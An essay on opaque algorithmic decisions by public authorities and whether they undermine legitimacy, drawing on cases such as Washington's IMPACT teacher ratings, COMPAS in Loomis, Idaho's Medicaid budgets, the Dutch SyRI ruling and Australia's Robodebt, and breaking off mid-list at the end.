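# Unexplained algorithmic decisions and the legitimacy of public authority

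## Opaque decisions, explanation and legitimacy

Public authorities use algorithms to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, which businesses to inspect, who gets a visa and who must stay at home. A decision system is opaque when its workings are hidden or when people cannot understand them, and a person affected by a decision may find that nobody can explain it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether opacity damages legitimacy, the moral right of a public body to exercise power, or only makes some decisions worse.

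### The Washington teachers

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C., began rating teachers under a system called IMPACT. For those who taught reading or mathematics in grades four to eight, half of the rating at first came from a "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of how much the teacher had raised pupils' test results. Mathematica Policy Research, a private contractor, calculated the score by comparing a class's actual results with the results it had predicted. A teacher rated "minimally effective" two years in a row could be dismissed, according to *Improving Teacher Quality* (2015), part of the National Research Council's evaluation of the city's schools.

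Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, lost her job this way in July 2011. Bill Turque of The Washington Post (2012) reported in *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired* that classroom observers had given her 3.2 points out of 4. But her pupils averaged 54.2 in reading, where Mathematica had predicted 59, and fell more than six points short in mathematics. She wrote to the central office demanding to know how this one score could differ so much from all her other data. She suspected that the predictions were too high, because fourteen of her 25 pupils came from a school where an unusual number of answer sheets showed wrong answers changed to right ones, which may have inflated their earlier scores. The appeal panel replied that cheating was outside its remit and that the score therefore remained valid. Jason Kamras, the official behind IMPACT, stood by the evaluation and said of the gap between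 her observations and her score, "Sometimes it's just not possible to know for sure."

The method was public by the time Wysocki was dismissed, but not in July 2010, when the district made its first dismissals under IMPACT. Value-added scores made up half the rating of 26 of the 165 teachers dismissed in that round, according to The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom*. Another article on the same site, *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*, criticized the lack of a technical report to check the scores against. Isenberg and Hock (2010) supplied one a month later, in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added for IMPACT and TEAM*. Wysocki could therefore have read how the model worked in general a year before her dismissal, but this would not have told her why her own score was so low. Another teacher, Sarah Bax, asked more generally how the district could justify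 evaluating people by a measure it was unable to explain, as Vredenburgh (2022) recounts in *The Right to Explanation*.

### Kinds of algorithmic decision

Some systems make decisions on their own, while others support a human decision. BOSCO, a Spanish government program, checks whether applicants for a discount on their electricity bills count as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers. Civio (2025), a Spanish transparency foundation, describes it as deciding who receives the discount. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, estimates the risk a defendant poses, and a judge then decides whether to detain the person before trial. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) treats both kinds together, as systems that automate decisions about people "either wholly or in part".

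An official's signature does not show that a person judged the case, so the line between human and automated decisions should not be drawn too sharply. Officials dismissed Wysocki and heard her appeal, and the value-added score was formally one input among several. But the score carried half the weight, fixed rules turned the weighted total into a rating, and the panel declined to examine the basis for the score.

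Systems also differ in where their rules come from. In a program like BOSCO, people write the rules, usually by translating a regulation into code, such as "if income is below a certain limit, grant the discount". In machine learning, a computer derives the rules from past data, and nobody chooses them one by one. The Washington model combines the two approaches. Statisticians chose about a dozen variables, including a pupil's earlier scores, attendance, special-education status and eligibility for free lunch, and then estimated from the data how much each should count. *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year*, a later report by Mathematica, lists the weights. A trained reader can therefore follow a model even if it learns from data.

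### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. The philosopher Seth Lazar draws on this division in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) and names the sources of opacity as secrecy, complexity and inscrutability.

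The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where somebody knows how the system works and will not tell. Civio first asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018 and spent seven years in dispute with the government. On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to hand it over (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025) and refused to treat national security or intellectual property as an absolute bar. Disclosure addresses this kind of opacity because a programmer can then compare the code with the regulation it is supposed to apply. The ruling matters beyond BOSCO, since Civio is now preparing requests for algorithms in social security and public employment services (Vink, 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*).

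Complexity is different, because the obstacle is the number of parts and the ways they interact. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports that calculation errors in Washington gave 44 teachers the wrong rating in the 2012–13 school year, 22 too low and 22 too high, and that the district dismissed one teacher as a result. Politico (2014) quoted the chief operating officer of the contractor, Mathematica, who traced the errors to "a very small typo" introduced during a program upgrade. Mathematica wrote and maintained the code, so it had full access to it, and the wrong ratings still went out. Publishing the code might have helped someone catch the mistake sooner, but it would not have made a long program shorter or easier to read. Lazar adds a reason to expect the problem to grow. A computer system can work without any one person understanding all of it, so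 its builders keep adding parts as long as the results improve.

A learned model remains inscrutable even after full disclosure if it follows patterns that people cannot interpret. Lazar points to models that weigh billions of relations among variables and lack the regularities people rely on when they read a formula. In a simple scoring rule, more income always moves the result in the same direction, but in a large learned model it may raise one applicant's score and lower another's, or have no effect until it crosses some unmarked point and then change the outcome completely. Governments have begun to use such models. Stone and Mittelstadt mention a trial of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant running on OpenAI's ChatGPT that answered the public's questions about British government services. It gave information and did not rule on claims, so it is a better example of the technology than of a decision.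 But if such an assistant wrongly told a widow that she did not qualify for a payment, neither she nor an engineer could work out why from the numbers inside the model, even if OpenAI published all of them.

In practice, these sources of opacity mix. The National Research Council's reviewers had the Washington documentation and had commissioned an expert to assess the model, but they could not determine how the district converted most teachers' percentile ranks into scores on the four-point scale. The problem was missing documents and had little to do with mathematics. What Burrell calls technical illiteracy can accompany any of the other sources, because it depends on the reader rather than the system. BOSCO's code is now open, but it is still opaque to an applicant who cannot read code.

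### Explanation, justification and statement of reasons

People who ask "why?" about a decision may want different things. Suppose Ana, who lives with her son, applies for a heating allowance and the agency refuses.

An *explanation* is information that lets its audience understand how or why a decision came about. In Ana's case, it might be that the agency's program looked up her household in the tax register, found an income of €14,200, compared it with a limit of €13,000 and refused her, and that the register held last year's figure, from before she lost her job.

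A *statement of reasons* gives the facts and rules on which an agency based its decision, in a form the person affected can challenge. If the decision depended on income, for example, the letter would cite the article of the regulation that sets the limit for a household of two, state the income figure and its source, and explain how to appeal. The person could then reply that the figure is out of date.

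A *justification* is an account of why the refusal was permissible or right. The agency might argue that money for heating is scarce, that it should go first to the poorest households, and that the legislature set a reasonable limit, which the agency applies to everyone alike. These reasons do not describe what happened inside the program.

The three do not always match. Suppose a machine-learning model had marked Ana's claim as likely fraud, and a clerk who saw the mark searched her file for a ground of refusal and found the income figure. The letter would be identical and might be legally sound, but it would mislead her about why her claim was refused. Or suppose her income really was too high, but the program refused her because of an unrelated bug. The refusal would then have a justification that played no part in producing it.

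Philosophers' terms overlap only partly with these. Vredenburgh distinguishes causal explanations from intentional ones, which give the actor's motives, and from normative ones, which give the reasons in favour of the act. Her normative explanations are close to justification as the term is used here. For Lazar, explaining something means giving an audience the information it needs for a justified understanding of it, and that information depends on the audience's goals and capacities. Ana wants to know which figure to correct, whereas an auditor looking for the bug would want the code.

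### Legitimacy, authority and what people believe

Legitimacy is a public body's moral right to exercise power, including the power to enforce its decisions. Authority is the power to create duties in others by deciding or commanding. A council that tows a badly parked car exercises power over the owner without telling her to do anything. When it orders her to pay a fine, it also claims authority, because the order is meant to create a duty to pay.

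Lazar uses "legitimacy" differently from the definition above. He calls power legitimate when those who hold it keep within the limits on its use, and he reserves "authority" for the right to hold it at all. He thus separates the questions of *how* someone exercises power (legitimacy), *who* may exercise it (authority) and *what* ends it serves. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow these three questions but use "legitimacy" for the question of who, which is closer to the definition above. They apply the word to private firms as well as public bodies.

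Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a body or a decision is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber grounded systems of authority in such beliefs, and many social scientists have followed him. Surveys can measure the belief, but it can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of Enron, which the public took for an upstanding company until its misconduct came out. They think automated systems make such mistakes more likely because people stop questioning what they use every day, calculation looks objective, and the systems are often proprietary, so outsiders have little to judge by. The belief still matters, since public support determines whether a system can keep running, and losing it can force changes. But a finding that citizens accept an algorithm does not settle whether the agency has the right to use it on them.

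Stone and Mittelstadt also find that writing on algorithms confuses legitimacy with the qualities of a good decision. They cite work that bases the legitimacy of automated systems on accuracy, on fairness, or on the efficiency and expertise for which legislatures delegate power to agencies. As a counterexample, they note that you may be a far better investor than your friend, careful and devoted to her interests, and still have no right to manage her money. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, reject this conclusion for political power. They hold that a government gets its right to rule from governing well enough compared with the feasible alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that this does not answer the complaint about why these people and not others should decide.

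In their view, the 44 wrong ratings in Washington prove that the scores were inaccurate but do not settle whether the district had the right to use scores to dismiss teachers. Even perfectly accurate scores would not settle that. They do accept that a grant of power can come with conditions on how its holder uses it, and that someone who breaks those conditions acts outside the grant and therefore illegitimately.

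### The argument from opacity

One way to link opacity with legitimacy is to say that explanation is a condition of that kind. The argument has three steps:

1. Public authority is legitimate only if those who exercise it can explain their decisions to the people subject to it.
2. Some algorithmic decisions are ones that nobody can explain to those people.
3. Such decisions therefore undermine the legitimacy of the authority that makes them.

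Versions of the case against opaque decisions appear in philosophy and in law. Vredenburgh starts from the individual's interest in being able to speak up for herself to those who make decisions about her, and Lazar from the public's need to check how it is governed. A Spanish law article, *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), calls the opaque use of algorithms by public bodies contrary to the rule of law. It argues that an algorithm settles decisions in advance, much as a regulation does, and should therefore meet the same transparency standards.

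Several words in the argument are ambiguous. "Explain" may mean giving a true account of how the system reached its result, stating reasons, or justifying the decision. Wysocki learned that her class had scored 54.2 against a prediction of 59, which is a reason of sorts, but not whether the prediction was sound. The argument also leaves unclear whether an authority must explain each decision when it makes it or only be able to explain it on request. "Nobody can" covers both a contractor that refuses to release its code, where a court order would help, and a model that its own makers cannot interpret.

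The explanation might be owed to the decision subject (the person about whom the authority decides), to a judge or expert acting for her, or to the political community at large. The Spanish court ordered the release of BOSCO's code to a foundation, which can study it on the public's behalf. An individual applicant would still not learn from this why she was refused.

"Undermine" may mean destroy or merely weaken, and the damage may affect one decision, one programme or the whole state. Wysocki's dismissal could have been illegitimate without making IMPACT as a whole illegitimate, and even if IMPACT was illegitimate, the city could have kept its right to run schools and to dismiss teachers by other means. Stone and Mittelstadt's position affects how far the damage extends, because they assume that legitimate powers need no new justification when their holder automates them, unless automation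 changes who holds the power or what it allows them to do. A contractor that decides how to measure good teaching may be a new holder of power, even if the school system that hired it is not.

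## The duty of public authorities to give reasons

Public bodies had to explain their decisions long before they used computers. When an agency cancels a licence or cuts a benefit, the law often obliges it to state its reasons, and a court may annul a decision made without them. This duty is the closest existing law comes to the first premise of the argument from opacity, that those who hold legitimate authority must be able to explain their decisions to the people subject to it. But the duty is narrower than the premise, because the law accepts some decisions without explanation.

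### What reasons do

An official who has to write down a reason for refusing a claim must first find one, and may notice while looking that the file does not support the refusal. But Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that having to explain a decision can make it worse as well as better, and that people are often wrong about why they decided as they did.

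Reasons also make an appeal possible, because a claimant who knows only the result has to guess what to contest. The federal appeals court that covers Texas applies this principle to dismissals of public employees. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case about a scoring system much like Washington's, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that a teacher must be told the cause for dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it.

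Reasons also guide what people do next. The applicant learns what to change before she tries again, and officials learn how to treat the next case. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, adds that large public programmes divide the work between people who set the goals, people who write the criteria and people who apply them. Each group needs explanations from the others. If caseworkers cannot tell why a tool gives odd results for a group such as self-employed parents, the people who wrote the criteria may never hear about the problem.

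Finally, giving reasons shows respect, since it treats the person as someone who can judge the decision and answer back. The Houston judge quoted a Supreme Court opinion that comes close to this idea when it says that one purpose of fair procedure is to give the individual "a feeling that the government has dealt with him fairly". But a well-written letter that gives a false reason could produce the same feeling. It would raise perceived legitimacy while leaving the person less able to defend herself than if the authority had openly refused to explain.

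### How a reason binds its giver

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If an agency refuses Ana's heating allowance because her household's income exceeds €13,000, it has taken a position on every household above that limit, including many it has never looked at. Had it refused her without giving a reason, it would have said nothing about anyone else. Someone who gives a reason therefore commits to deciding like cases alike. The agency can still treat the next household differently, but it then has to point to a difference that matters or admit that its first reason was too broad.

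This explains both why reasons are valuable and why deciders sometimes avoid them. The next applicant can hold the agency to what it told Ana, but the agency may regret having settled cases whose facts it does not yet know. Schauer took seriously the many legal settings where decisions come without reasons, and he did not conclude that every decision should have them. An official can also avoid most of the commitment that reasons create by writing that she "considered all the circumstances", which gives the applicant almost nothing to contest.

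A learned model lacks the public commitment that comes with giving reasons, although it may seem to deliver the consistency that Schauer describes because it usually returns the same score for the same inputs. Two applicants with slightly different files may get different results, and unless somebody can state which difference mattered, neither can argue that it should not have mattered.

### The duty in European, English and American law

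In the European Union, the duty is general and written. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union's legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's obligation to give reasons part of the right to good administration. Both provisions apply to the Union's own institutions. National agencies owe reasons mainly under national law and, when they apply EU law, under principles that the Court of Justice has developed. The Court expects a statement of reasons to set out the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. It treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, so judges can annul a decision on that ground even if it might have been lawful in substance.

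English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Many statutes do, and where they do not, judges ask whether fairness requires reasons in the particular case. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had set a longer minimum term than the judges recommended, partly because a prisoner without reasons could not know whether he had grounds to go to court. In the same year, a lower court refused to make a funding council explain the grade it had given a dental institute's research, because it considered the grade an academic judgment. Where the duty applies, the reasons may be short, but the reader must be able to understand how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute.

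In American constitutional law, the right to reasons depends first on what a person stands to lose. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process, and courts count existing welfare benefits and many public jobs as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials who stop welfare payments to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process a person is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken deprivation and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Because the risk of error is part of this test, it affects how American judges think about opaque software. European data protection law and the EU's AI Act add separate rights to information about automated decisions.

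### No new reasons after the fact

In American law, judges assess an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2020, after the Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The department's original reason was that the programme was unlawful. When a lower court found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary wrote a memorandum with further policy reasons, which the Supreme Court declined to consider. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons, but to rely on new ones it must make a new decision and follow the required procedures.

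English judges reached a similar position in *Ermakov* (1995). Westminster council had told a homeless family that it could not confirm their account of harassment in Greece. In court, an official swore that the council had accepted the account and had refused for a different reason. The Court of Appeal held that a council could use new evidence to clarify its stated reasons but not to replace them. If a council could replace its reasons in court, it would have little cause to think carefully before deciding, and applicants would have prepared their appeals against a ground it no longer defended.

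The bar on late reasons does not exclude a false reason given on time. If a clerk refuses Ana because of a fraud flag but cites her income in the refusal letter, the bar does not apply when the authority gives the same reason in court. Jennifer Cobbe, a legal scholar, has suggested that English law may need a way for the named official to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what a record must preserve for a later reader to review a decision. Brandes considers a record sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work through the decision again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these uses, including who or what decided, on what material, under which rule and how that rule applied, what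 the outcome does not establish, and where a challenge should go. A sufficient record may describe a wrong decision, in which case it allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

Software can check whether the fields are filled in and the dates agree, but not whether the answers are true. When Brandes ran four automatic checks on invented records, a false record passed them all. Forms also make it easy to give empty answers. Brandes examined 25 real statements of the kind an EU law requires from online platforms to explain why they restricted content or an account. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small and concerns private companies, but a public agency that fills in its letters from a menu would face the same temptation.

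### Decisions that need no reasons

A criminal jury in England or the United States can convict someone of a crime that carries a life sentence without giving reasons. However, the defendant has heard the evidence in open court and has heard the judge tell the jurors what the prosecution must prove. An appeal court can consider whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on that evidence. The verdict also sets no precedent, so the lack of a stated reason that would apply to similar cases does less harm. This exception to the duty to give reasons is not justified where these safeguards are weak. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, but found the trial unfair because the jury had answered only brief, general questions and the defendant could not tell which evidence had persuaded it.

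The organizers of a lottery give losers no reason for the result because there is none beyond the draw itself. They can still justify drawing lots, for example when there are more eligible people than places and no relevant difference between those people. Outsiders can also check whether the draw was random without explaining any single result. The American government holds such a draw for up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results after it found that, because of a programming error, most of the winners had come from the first two days of applications.

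Tax authorities audit some returns at random, and the people selected learn only that the selection was random. An audit is a burden, but it does not decide what the taxpayer owes, and the authority must give reasons if it later sends her a bill. Random selection also implies no suspicion. An authority that selects people by a risk score cannot defend unexplained selection on that ground, because it is making a claim about them that may be false.

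Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute exceptions more generally to the time that explanations take. Society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects somebody else, there is reason to suspect a mistake, and finding it would allow some remedy. They add that weak grounds for suspicion can be enough if the injury is grave. However, the condition about suspicion is hard to meet when a decision is opaque, because a person who sees only the result may have no way to notice that it is wrong. Sarah Wysocki had grounds for suspicion only because of the erased answers at her pupils' former school.

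A state cannot rely on any of these defences if it cuts a disabled man's care budget using a formula it will not show him. The formula is meant to measure his needs, and the cut takes effect even though he has not seen the evidence. A case like this reached the federal courts in Idaho.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor visited the participant and ticked boxes on a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and a computer program turned the answers into a spending limit. The arithmetic was simple. For one participant, the program started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments to reach a total. When the state cut budgets in 2011, participants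 sued. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them, the state at first called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

The notices came with a copy of the form and the calculation, but the courts still found that they did not give adequate reasons. A participant could see which answers had lowered his budget but not why the assessor now thought he needed less help. The federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a notice must contain the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The next year the US District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), rejected the state's third attempt at a notice because it would have let an assessor tick a box marked "verified" without saying what she had relied on.

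The lawsuit also revealed that the formula was built on poor data. The state had started with 3,512 records, thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and built the formula on the 733 that its software could use. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula set too low a budget for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, but they had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished manual review of contested budgets, staff had raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered.

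The US District Court for the District of Idaho held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. It had already found the notices unconstitutional, so the opacity and the faulty tool were separate wrongs, and correcting one would not have corrected the other. But the secrecy had also protected the faulty tool, since nobody outside the department could discover the state of the data until the case forced the department to disclose it.

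The court also recognized that reasons do little for people who cannot use them. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and most of one coordinator's clients could not read the notice. Participants could inspect the assessor's scoring booklet but could not produce it at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright. The judge ordered the state to plan for the booklet's use in appeals and to find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. Under a later settlement, participants may copy their scoring booklets and the state must write clearer notices, as the National Law Review reports in *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

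### A secret risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, kept the tool's weights secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information that had helped put him in prison.

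In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because the score had not decided the case. Loomis had received the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers, such as the entry for twelve earlier arrests, although he could not see how the program weighed them. The court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population.

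On this view, the judge has the duty to give reasons and may look at an opaque score as long as his stated reasons would be enough without it. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged a sentence that never mentioned COMPAS. The score's opacity therefore did not make the sentence unlawful in this case.

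The judge said that he had used the score to corroborate his findings. It would have been of little use to him unless it made him surer that Loomis was dangerous, and in that case part of what influenced him remained secret. The warnings do not solve this problem, because a judge who learns that the weights are unknown still does not know how far to discount the score.

### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district made the same defence, that the score was only one factor among several, and the judge did not believe it. From 2012 to 2014, value-added scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers, and it defined "ineffective" by the score. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard such a score.

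SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores with a program it would not show to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the results, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would have. Mistakes were hard to correct. The district told staff that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score would therefore have needed the data behind all the others.

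The judge relied on an earlier case in which the aviation authority had dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods did not replace a chance to test the samples. In May 2017 the judge applied the same reasoning to Houston and let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial. By that standard, the technical report on Washington's model would not have been enough for Wysocki unless she could also get the data to check her own score.

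All the teachers' other claims failed, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to serve any rational purpose. The judge wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Houston is thus the clearest example among these cases of opacity itself being the alleged wrong, since no teacher had to prove that her score was mistaken. But the judge objected to secrecy because it left mistakes undetected, and he counted only departures from the company's own method as mistakes, so a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly would not have counted as one.

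The ruling left the case undecided, and the parties settled that October. The judge had not ordered SAS to reveal its trade secrets. In his view, if a policy depends on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. After the settlement, the American Federation of Teachers said that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the constitutional standard.

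### The Dutch fraud-detection system

A Dutch case tested a whole statute, whereas the American cases had concerned particular budgets, sentences and jobs. The statute authorised SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system that linked different public bodies' records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. Officials did not notify those people individually, although anyone could ask whether a register contained a report about them. Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation challenged the law. The government would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them.

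On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation had no binding effect. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a proper aim, but Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, and the court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". According to the University of Antwerp's summary, the court saw a risk that such models discriminate and wanted the law to give citizens verifiable insight into the model.

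The judges objected that neither they nor the public could establish whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They treated this opacity as a gap in the state's justification for using people's data, which the state had to fill. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) list two further principles that the legislation failed to meet: a body should use data only for a defined purpose and should collect no more than it needs. Publishing the model would not in itself have corrected those two failures.

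SyRI had to search many people's records to select a few, and the selection marked those few as suspects. This made it different from a random audit, although the government could have pointed out that a SyRI report, like an audit, only led to an investigation.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on simple averaging and used no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax office records, evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported to the welfare agency. If the average was higher and she did not produce payslips or other proof, sometimes for work done years before, the agency treated the difference as hidden income and demanded money back.

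A hypothetical worker, Mia, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights when she was out of work. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies, but people who move in and out of work are the ones who most often need benefits.

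The law based benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, and an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student who had received such a demand, and the Federal Court declared that her alleged debt had no valid basis. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In July 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

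Robodebt is hard to reconcile with the view that opacity is what makes automated decisions illegitimate. Its rule was easy to understand, and the government could have printed it in each letter, with the tax figure and the full calculation. That explanation would have been true and complete, but the debts would still have been unlawful because the agency had no power to raise them on that basis.

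A proper statement of reasons might have done more. It would have had to state both the fact the agency relied on, an annual average, and the rule, which concerned fortnightly earnings. Any lawyer who read it would have seen that the two did not match. The agency's first letters instead asked people to check their income, without explaining that the agency would average the figure if they did not respond. In effect, the letters left recipients to disprove debts that the government should have had to establish.

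Secrecy inside the government also kept the scheme going, according to the Royal Commission. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year omitted any mention of averaging and included a statement that no change in the law was necessary. An outside law firm also doubted the method in 2018, and the department left that advice in draft. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to a higher body. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so people who later received demands could not read his rulings.

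## The public's ability to check how it is governed

Secrecy about a decision can harm people who had no part in it. Leaving the tribunal rulings against Robodebt unpublished, for example, hid the scheme's legal weakness from voters as well as from welfare recipients. Several philosophers defend a publicity requirement for legitimacy, under which members of a political community must be able to find out whether those who hold power over them exercise it legitimately. This requirement applies whatever reasons the person concerned receives. If these philosophers are right, the first premise of the argument from opacity rests on more than the individual's need to contest a decision.

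### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) asked whether public decisions could lose legitimacy because people no longer understood how the government reached them. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so shape what people inside and outside the system can do. A tax authority would fit this description if its software searched financial records and recommended whom to audit, even if an official approved every audit.

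Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of procedures for making public decisions. He holds that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that this reliance leaves less room for both. His concern is with reasoning that people cannot follow, and he uses the word "opacity" only for that. He distinguishes it from the more familiar privacy objection to covert data collection, which is about control over personal information.

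The first premise assumes that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court would be objectionable if it abused witnesses to reach accurate verdicts, or if it treated everyone with respect but kept reaching harmful decisions. Danaher models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if some people are better at answering political questions, that alone does not entitle them to rule, because rulers must also be able to justify their procedures in terms that the governed can grasp. Experts may fail at this, sometimes because they cannot put what they know into words. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail.

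Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. In an ordinary warehouse, books are kept with other books, so a new worker soon learns where things are. Amazon's software assigns each item to wherever there is space, records its barcode and plots a route for the worker who fetches it. She knows the arrangement is meant to save space and time, but she could not find anything without the program. Danaher fears that public administration could end up in the same condition through small steps, each taken for a good reason. He doubts that governments can avoid this by choosing simpler software, since companies keep their code secret, learned models are hard to interpret, and each new program runs on top of older ones.

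Danaher says people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax program uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it picks them out. They do not need every detail. Washington's value-added model probably did fairly well by this standard once the technical report was out, although Sarah Wysocki still could not check her own score.

The second premise also depends on how much people understood before a program was introduced, and few taxpayers ever knew how inspectors chose returns to audit. Danaher also weighs opacity against possible benefits. Software may help a short-staffed tax authority collect money for public services, and a carefully built system might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore argues against simply dismantling such systems. He considers ways of keeping people involved, starting with human review, but doubts that any of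 them would be enough alone.

If benefits can outweigh opacity, the argument supports a weaker premise than the one stated. Opacity counts against a procedure's legitimacy, and a government needs a good reason to accept it, but opacity does not automatically remove the government's right to decide. Even under this weaker premise, the government must do more than publish its code, because many people who apply for Spain's electricity discount could not afford a programmer to read BOSCO's code for them.

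### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

Danaher borrows from other theories the claim that legitimate procedures must be understandable. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a reason for this requirement. He writes that just institutions "must be able to display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons" (quoted in Brinkmann 2023, *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*). Christiano starts from the idea that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what equality requires, misjudge what others need and tend to favour themselves. Nobody can safely assume they are being treated equally, so people have an interest in seeing that they receive equal treatment as well as in receiving it.

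Suppose a city repairs streets in an order set by a secret formula, and the formula happens to be fair. Residents of the street that waits longest cannot tell whether they were unlucky or whether the city holds them in contempt. On Christiano's view, the city has treated them justly by using a fair formula but has failed them because they cannot see that it is fair. He requires that a person of ordinary ability who makes a reasonable effort be able to see that the institution follows a principle of equality. This does not require complete openness, and he accepts that a court may sit in private when the defendant is a child.

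Christiano had legislatures mainly in mind, since elections give citizens a visibly equal say in making law. Agencies and courts hold no elections of this kind for each decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) relies on Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari for the test that applies to them: a public authority must be able to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that is accessible to the people concerned. The reasoning is that agencies derive their authority from carrying out what a democratic legislature has decided, and citizens need to see that they do. A decision is then legitimate only if it meets three conditions:

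- It serves the ends that the democratic legislature has set.
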